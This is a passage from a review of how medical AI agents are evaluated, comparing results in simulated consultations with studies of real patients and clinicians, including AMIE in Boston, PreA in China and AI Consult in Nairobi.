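The agent's failure to talk to patients is a more serious finding. In the pneumonia case, the emergency physician began by talking to the patient, while the agent typically did so only after starting several treatments, such as oxygen. Body Interact doesn't require the conversation for success, so the agent wasn't penalized for leaving most of it out. But a patient like the 67-year-old woman with the cough could be harmed, because she mentions her warfarin only if somebody asks. The agent also ordered more tests than the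 emergency physician. On the two emergency cases that the physician completed, the agent's tests cost an average of $660, compared with $346 for the physician's.

Meincke and colleagues also report that the agent's confidence was well calibrated, meaning that it was right about as often as its stated probabilities implied, but their main evidence doesn't support this. They grouped the agent's estimates by the probability it gave to the correct diagnosis, and found that its first choice was always right when that probability was above 60%. This result was guaranteed, because a diagnosis with a probability above 50% must be the first choice. A proper check would group the estimates by the probability the agent gave to its own first choice, because a doctor using the agent wouldn't know which diagnosis was correct.

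### Second opinions from emergency records

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast-imaging unit in Barcelona, compares MIRA and AMIE with the model in a third study, which Brodeur and colleagues published in *Science* in April 2026. He thinks AMIE can interview like a physician, MIRA can work like one inside a hospital, and the third model can reason like one. The 2024 preprint of that paper had a bolder title, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*.

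The paper's best-known experiment used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1 and two attending physicians each wrote a differential diagnosis at three points in each case, using the record as it stood at the time. Two other physicians scored the lists without being told who had written them, and could rarely tell. The table shows how often o1's lists and each physician's lists included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

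| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was ahead of the better physician by nine patients out of 76. By admission, its lead was two patients, so its advantage was greatest when the record contained the least information. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". Hospital staff had gathered that data, so the experiment didn't test whether o1 could question a patient. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, and note that emergency doctors often care less about the exact diagnosis than about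 who needs treatment now and who can go home.

The other experiments used written cases and an earlier version, o1-preview. On five cases about managing patients, the model's median score was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians with their usual references and 41% for physicians who could also use GPT-4. On six diagnostic cases, it scored 97%, compared with 74% for physicians with their usual references, but with so few cases the difference was not statistically significant. The model also wasn't significantly better than physicians at listing the diagnoses a doctor must not miss.

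The physicians' scores on the six diagnostic cases come from an earlier randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. Of the fifty physicians, the half who used GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and the half who didn't had a median of 74%. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%, so a model's score on its own is a poor guide to how well a doctor who uses it will do. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have prompted GPT-4 badly or dismissed answers that contradicted their first impression, but they didn't test either explanation.

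### Knowing medicine and practising it

Like models, physicians do worse in simulated consultations than their medical knowledge would predict. All ten physicians in the MIRA study were qualified to practise, but they diagnosed only between 71% and 78% of patients correctly in the simulator. So when a model that does well on exams scores 60% on a simulated consultation, some of the 40-point shortfall is due to the simulation. This weakens the case that models know medicine but can't practise it, as Gong, Bang and colleagues' review of medical benchmarks suggests.

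Some models can now carry a case from complaint to treatment in simulations. MIRA did this across eight common conditions, and the agent in Body Interact did it while the patient's state changed. Neither used a model that would count as advanced at the end of 2026. AMIE's results suggest that a model trained for consultations can question patients about as well as a primary care physician, at least by text.

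The claim holds up best for things that the tests don't force an agent to do. The Wharton agent skipped most of the conversation because the simulator didn't require it, and it ordered more tests than the expert because nothing made it limit spending. Better instructions might reduce both faults, as MAI-DxO's lower testing costs suggest, but an agent that has to be told to ask about a patient's medicines isn't yet practising as a careful doctor would. Some evidence also suggests that the best specialists still reason better than agents, though in the prenatal study it comes from only one chief physician.

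The studies provide little evidence about patients who aren't ill, although much of a primary care doctor's work is ruling disease out. Every patient in the main MIRA comparison had one of the eight diseases, and every Body Interact case was an acute illness. In ten of Tu and colleagues' 159 scenarios, the patient had no new worrying condition. AMIE seemed to do better than the physicians on these too, but ten cases are too few to be sure.

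## Whether simulated results hold with real patients

A simulated clinic is useful if its results predict something about real patients. At the very least, if one agent does better than another in the simulation, it should also do better in a clinic. Developers also need the agent to fail with the same kinds of patient in both settings, so that they fix the right faults. Anyone who reads a score of 80% as a success rate is making the stronger assumption that the agent would also succeed with about 80% of real patients.

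The direct check is to test the same agents on the same cases with simulated and real people, then plot one set of scores against the other. The line through the points has a slope of 1 if a 10-point rise in the simulated score goes with a 10-point rise in the real one, and a slope of 0 if the simulated scores don't predict the real ones. This is hard in a clinic, because no two patients have the same case and nobody would knowingly assign patients to a weak agent. The closest attempt so far used volunteers who played the patient.

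### Members of the public with a chatbot

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them one or two of ten everyday scenarios, which included a common cold, pneumonia and a bleed around the brain. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

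The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the NHS's. For comparison, the researchers also gave each model the full scenario and asked it the same questions.

| | Relevant condition named, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in chat with a participant | Right level of care, model alone |
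|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using these models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of their final answers and chose the right level of care in at most 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were significantly higher, at 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have.

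Information was lost at two points. The first loss, the drop from about 95% to about 69% in the table, happened because the models were missing some of the relevant information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of it. In seven of those, the participant added more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes of their own. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

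The second loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, when participants left roughly half of those suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were right. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were right, little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

The 95% for models alone is probably somewhat too high. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a model that names several conditions has more chances to be right than a participant, who named 1.33 on average. On the level-of-care question, which allowed only one answer, the gap between the models alone and people using them was much smaller.

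### What exam scores and simulated users predicted

Bean and colleagues tested the same three models on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly scored above the 60% passing mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. Some of these comparisons are shaky, because only six questions were about tinnitus and only ten about bleeds around the brain.

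The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, telling it to act as a patient without medical knowledge and consult the same three models. These simulated users chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, doing better than real people on both. They were also far too uniform, since in 26 of the 30 model-scenario pairings, all ten simulated users got the level of care right or all ten got it wrong.

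For the level of care, the slopes between simulated and real scores were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the three models. Low slopes were likely here because the simulated scores jump between 0% and 100%, a wider range than the human scores cover. That wider range doesn't explain the slopes for the conditions, which were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01. With only ten scenarios per model, the margins of error are wide, but there is no sign that the simulated scores predicted which scenarios people would find hard.

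This doesn't discredit every test with simulated patients. In most benchmarks for medical agents, the agent gives the diagnosis, so the second loss can't occur. The first loss is more relevant to them, but the study used general chatbots from 2024 with no instruction to take a history, whereas AMIE is built to ask questions. On the other hand, the participants had the whole case in writing, which a frightened patient with a vague pain would not have. Google Research's newer *SymptomAI* reports a randomised study in which 13,917 consenting participants each described their own symptoms to one of five prototype agents, which interviewed them and suggested possible diagnoses.

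### AMIE in a Boston clinic

AMIE had matched or beaten physicians in text chats with patient actors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients between April and November 2025, at a large primary care practice belonging to a Boston teaching hospital. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

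The patients had booked an urgent care appointment and chatted by text with AMIE from a computer at home up to five days beforehand. AMIE took a history, named some possible diagnoses and, if asked, suggested next steps to discuss with the clinician. The clinician received the transcript and a summary before the visit. AMIE also wrote a management plan, which neither the patient nor the clinician saw.

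A physician watched every chat live by screen-sharing and had to stop it if someone was in danger, the chat greatly distressed the patient, AMIE might cause clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. None of the 100 completed chats needed stopping, but the physicians stepped in with remarks three times. They checked one patient for a possible emergency, told another when to seek emergency care, and corrected AMIE when it described a past operation as still to come.

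None of the 100 chats was stopped, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The patients were also at fairly low risk, since clinic staff had already judged that none needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. The study therefore didn't test whether AMIE would send a real patient to hospital in time. Patients needed good enough English and a laptop or desktop computer, which probably helps explain why they were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients.

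#### Diagnoses and plans

Of the 100 patients, 98 attended their appointment. Eight weeks later, three internists who hadn't seen AMIE's output read each patient's chart and settled on a final diagnosis. That diagnosis, or something very close to it, was among AMIE's first seven suggestions for 88 patients (90%), among its first three for 73 (75%), and first for 55 (56%).

These are good results for an agent that couldn't examine patients or open their records, but the diagnoses used to score AMIE weren't fully independent of it. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so AMIE was scored against the judgement of a clinician who had been sent its list. If AMIE suggested a viral infection, the clinician agreed and the patient recovered, AMIE would be marked right whatever the real cause. The 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed provide better evidence, and AMIE's accuracy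 for them was somewhat lower, though still high.

Internists also rated AMIE's lists of diagnoses and its plans against the clinicians', without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in whether the plans were appropriate and safe, but rated the clinicians' plans significantly more practical and cost-effective. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues think AMIE considered a broader range of options because it knew less about the patient, which would lead to more tests.

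The blinding was only partly successful. Raters guessed who had written what in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The team also switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 chats because replies had become slow, so the results mix two models.

#### What the clinicians had read

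The clinicians could examine the patient, open the medical record and read AMIE's interview. They returned surveys for 60 cases. In 44 of those, they had read the transcript or summary before the visit, and in 57% of the 44 they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. The study therefore compares AMIE alone with clinicians who had AMIE's help. That makes the similar ratings more impressive for AMIE, but they don't show how the clinicians would have done without it.

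The study had no comparison group of patients who skipped the chat, so it can't show whether AMIE made visits shorter, diagnoses better or patients healthier. Clinicians said AMIE helped them prepare in 75% of the cases where they had read its output, but that is their impression of using it.

#### Where the simulations held up

The interviewing seems to have worked well with real patients too. Physicians who read the transcripts found the medication history inadequate in only one of 98 cases and the past medical history inadequate in two. An agent that interviews like this would probably learn that the 67-year-old woman with the cough takes warfarin.

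AMIE's lead over physicians in the studies with actors did not carry over to real patients. Physicians had to use text chat in those studies but saw the real patients in their normal way. The chat format may have held them back, although their access to AMIE's transcript may explain part of the change.

Actors' ratings were also a poor guide to how much real patients would trust AMIE. Real patients rated it lower than actors had in earlier studies, and fewer than half felt that it would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Unlike patients, actors have no private information at stake. Two of the 114 patients who started a chat wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their chart. One had a pregnancy-related concern and the other a mental health concern. A simulated patient built from either chart would have raised the wrong problem.

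### An intake assistant in two Chinese hospitals

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with a control group, which the AMIE study lacked. The chatbot, PreA, interviews patients before they see a specialist, then writes a report with their history, up to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers randomly assigned patients at two busy hospitals in western China to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or see the specialist as usual. They analysed data from 2,069 patients, who saw 111 specialists.

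| | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation with the specialist | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Patients' rating of ease of communication (out of 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Specialists' rating of the report's value (out of 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |

Patients who had help from staff got much the same results, so most people in the trial could manage the chatbot on their own. The 76 seconds saved is the most reliable result, because hospital systems recorded the times. Patients knew which group they were in, which may have raised their ratings. The specialists' ratings are even weaker evidence, because the report for the control group contained only the patient's age and sex.

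PreA mostly moved history-taking from the consultation to the chatbot. Patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so they spent longer answering questions overall, and specialists spent about 15 seconds reading the report. Tao and colleagues didn't measure whether patients recovered faster or whether the shorter consultations missed anything.

PreA's reports and the specialists' notes agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases and on the suggested tests in 70.7%. They disagreed in only 3% to 6%, and in the remaining cases the specialist had left that part of the notes blank. Specialists had read the report just before seeing the patient, so some of the agreement may come from PreA's influence. However, a classifier couldn't reliably tell the notes of patients who had used PreA from those of patients who hadn't, which suggests that the specialists weren't simply copying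 the reports.

PreA also allows a rare comparison of simulated and real results. Before the trial, experts rated its reports on 300 virtual patients at 4.56 out of 5 for history, 4.67 for diagnosis and 4.23 for tests. In the trial, the ratings were 4.73, 4.49 and 4.55, apparently on the same scale. The ratings were about as high with real patients, although the trial figures exclude the few cases in which PreA and the specialist disagreed.

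The trial doesn't show whether the ranking of agents would hold with real patients, because it tested only one version of PreA. The researchers had also used the virtual patients to choose between two versions, and they rejected the one trained further on 515 recorded consultations from Chinese primary care. That version had picked up the doctors' shortcuts and gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases.

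### A safety net for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses an AI tool called AI Consult that never talks to patients. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, see the patients and write notes in the electronic record. The tool uses GPT-4o to check the notes in the background and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge. The tool therefore covers history, tests, diagnosis and treatment, but only by checking the clinician's work.

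*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Physicians checked the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits for errors, without knowing which visits had used the tool. Most of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which paid for the study.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
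|---|---|---|
| History | 32% | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

The raters saw only the notes, so a clinician who asked about allergies but didn't write down the answer would look the same as one who never asked. Part of the 32% reduction may therefore reflect better note-taking. When GPT-4.1 judged the study's visits, it found a 22% reduction in treatment errors, while the physicians found 13%. This gap is a reason for caution about benchmarks that rely on LLM judges, especially when the judge and the tool come from the same company.

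When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those who had seen a clinician with AI Consult weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Judging by the last row of the table, the raters found treatment errors in roughly 55% of ordinary visits, yet nearly everyone who answered the phone was improving. Most illnesses in primary care get better anyway, so even a real reduction in errors may barely affect how patients feel a week later.

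#### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then measured patient outcomes directly in a trial at the same chain, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,347 of their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included coming back with the same symptoms, an unplanned move to hospital or emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

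Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it. Comparing patients within the same clinic is sensible, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment and isn't statistically significant is weak evidence that the tool helped.

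The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. They estimate that detecting modest changes in rare events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would take more than 100,000 patients.

The notes improved again. In 2,000 visits reviewed by Kenyan family physicians, clinicians with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of getting a better rating for both their diagnosis and their treatment plan. Having fewer mistakes in the notes had not led to measurably better health for patients within two weeks.

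Part of the reason may be that clinicians didn't always act on the advice. The physicians judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the physicians thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 284. As with the British volunteers, some of the model's good advice went unused. A benchmark that scores only the model's answers would still count that advice as a success.

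### How much evidence there is of each kind

Accuracy on cases, behaviour with patients and patient outcomes are separate kinds of evidence, and a good result on one doesn't establish the next. These are the human studies sorted by which part of the clinical process they tested:

| Study | Part of the clinical process | With people | Health outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Describing symptoms, possible conditions, level of care | 1,298 volunteers, invented cases | None |
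| AMIE in Boston | History and possible diagnoses; treatment plans on paper only | 98 patients | None compared |
| PreA | History, suggested diagnoses and tests | 2,069 patients | None |
| Korom and colleagues | Checks on a clinician's history, tests, diagnosis and treatment | 39,849 visits | No significant difference |
| Agweyu and colleagues | The same | 9,347 patients | No significant difference |

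Nearly all the research measures accuracy on cases, and the survey that Gong, Bang and colleagues cite found few evaluations that used data from real patient care. Only a handful of studies, mostly about intake, show how agents behave with patients. None of the studies in the table let an agent prescribe for patients or manage their care over several visits, so they provide no real-patient results to compare with the follow-up scores from simulations.

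Evidence on outcomes is the scarcest. In the table, it comes from one chain of clinics and one tool, which advises clinicians and doesn't act as an agent. Psychiatry has more evidence. The review *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* (2026) describes a growing number of randomised trials of conversational agents, but cautions against treating the effects in those trials as support for the accuracy figures from other studies.

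The Kenyan trial, published in June 2026, is the newest large trial covered here. In October 2026, Sorin and Klang's *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* reviewed studies of AI-assisted intake, including PreA and the AMIE clinic study, and concluded that the findings don't show whether AI helps clinicians identify a patient's main complaint more accurately. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a trial of conversational AI with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

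Sorin and Klang also propose a test of intake that is cheap and closer to what patients care about. Researchers would first ask each patient, in neutral words, what they would like to discuss. They would then check whether the agent asked about that concern and whether the summary included it, and count the patients whose main concern was missing or wrongly described. Asking patients first is useful because their account can differ from the physician's, which is the only one that simulated patients made from hospital notes reflect. In a study of 6,722 emergency patients that Sorin and Klang cite, the two accounts of the main complaint disagreed in 32.6% of cases.
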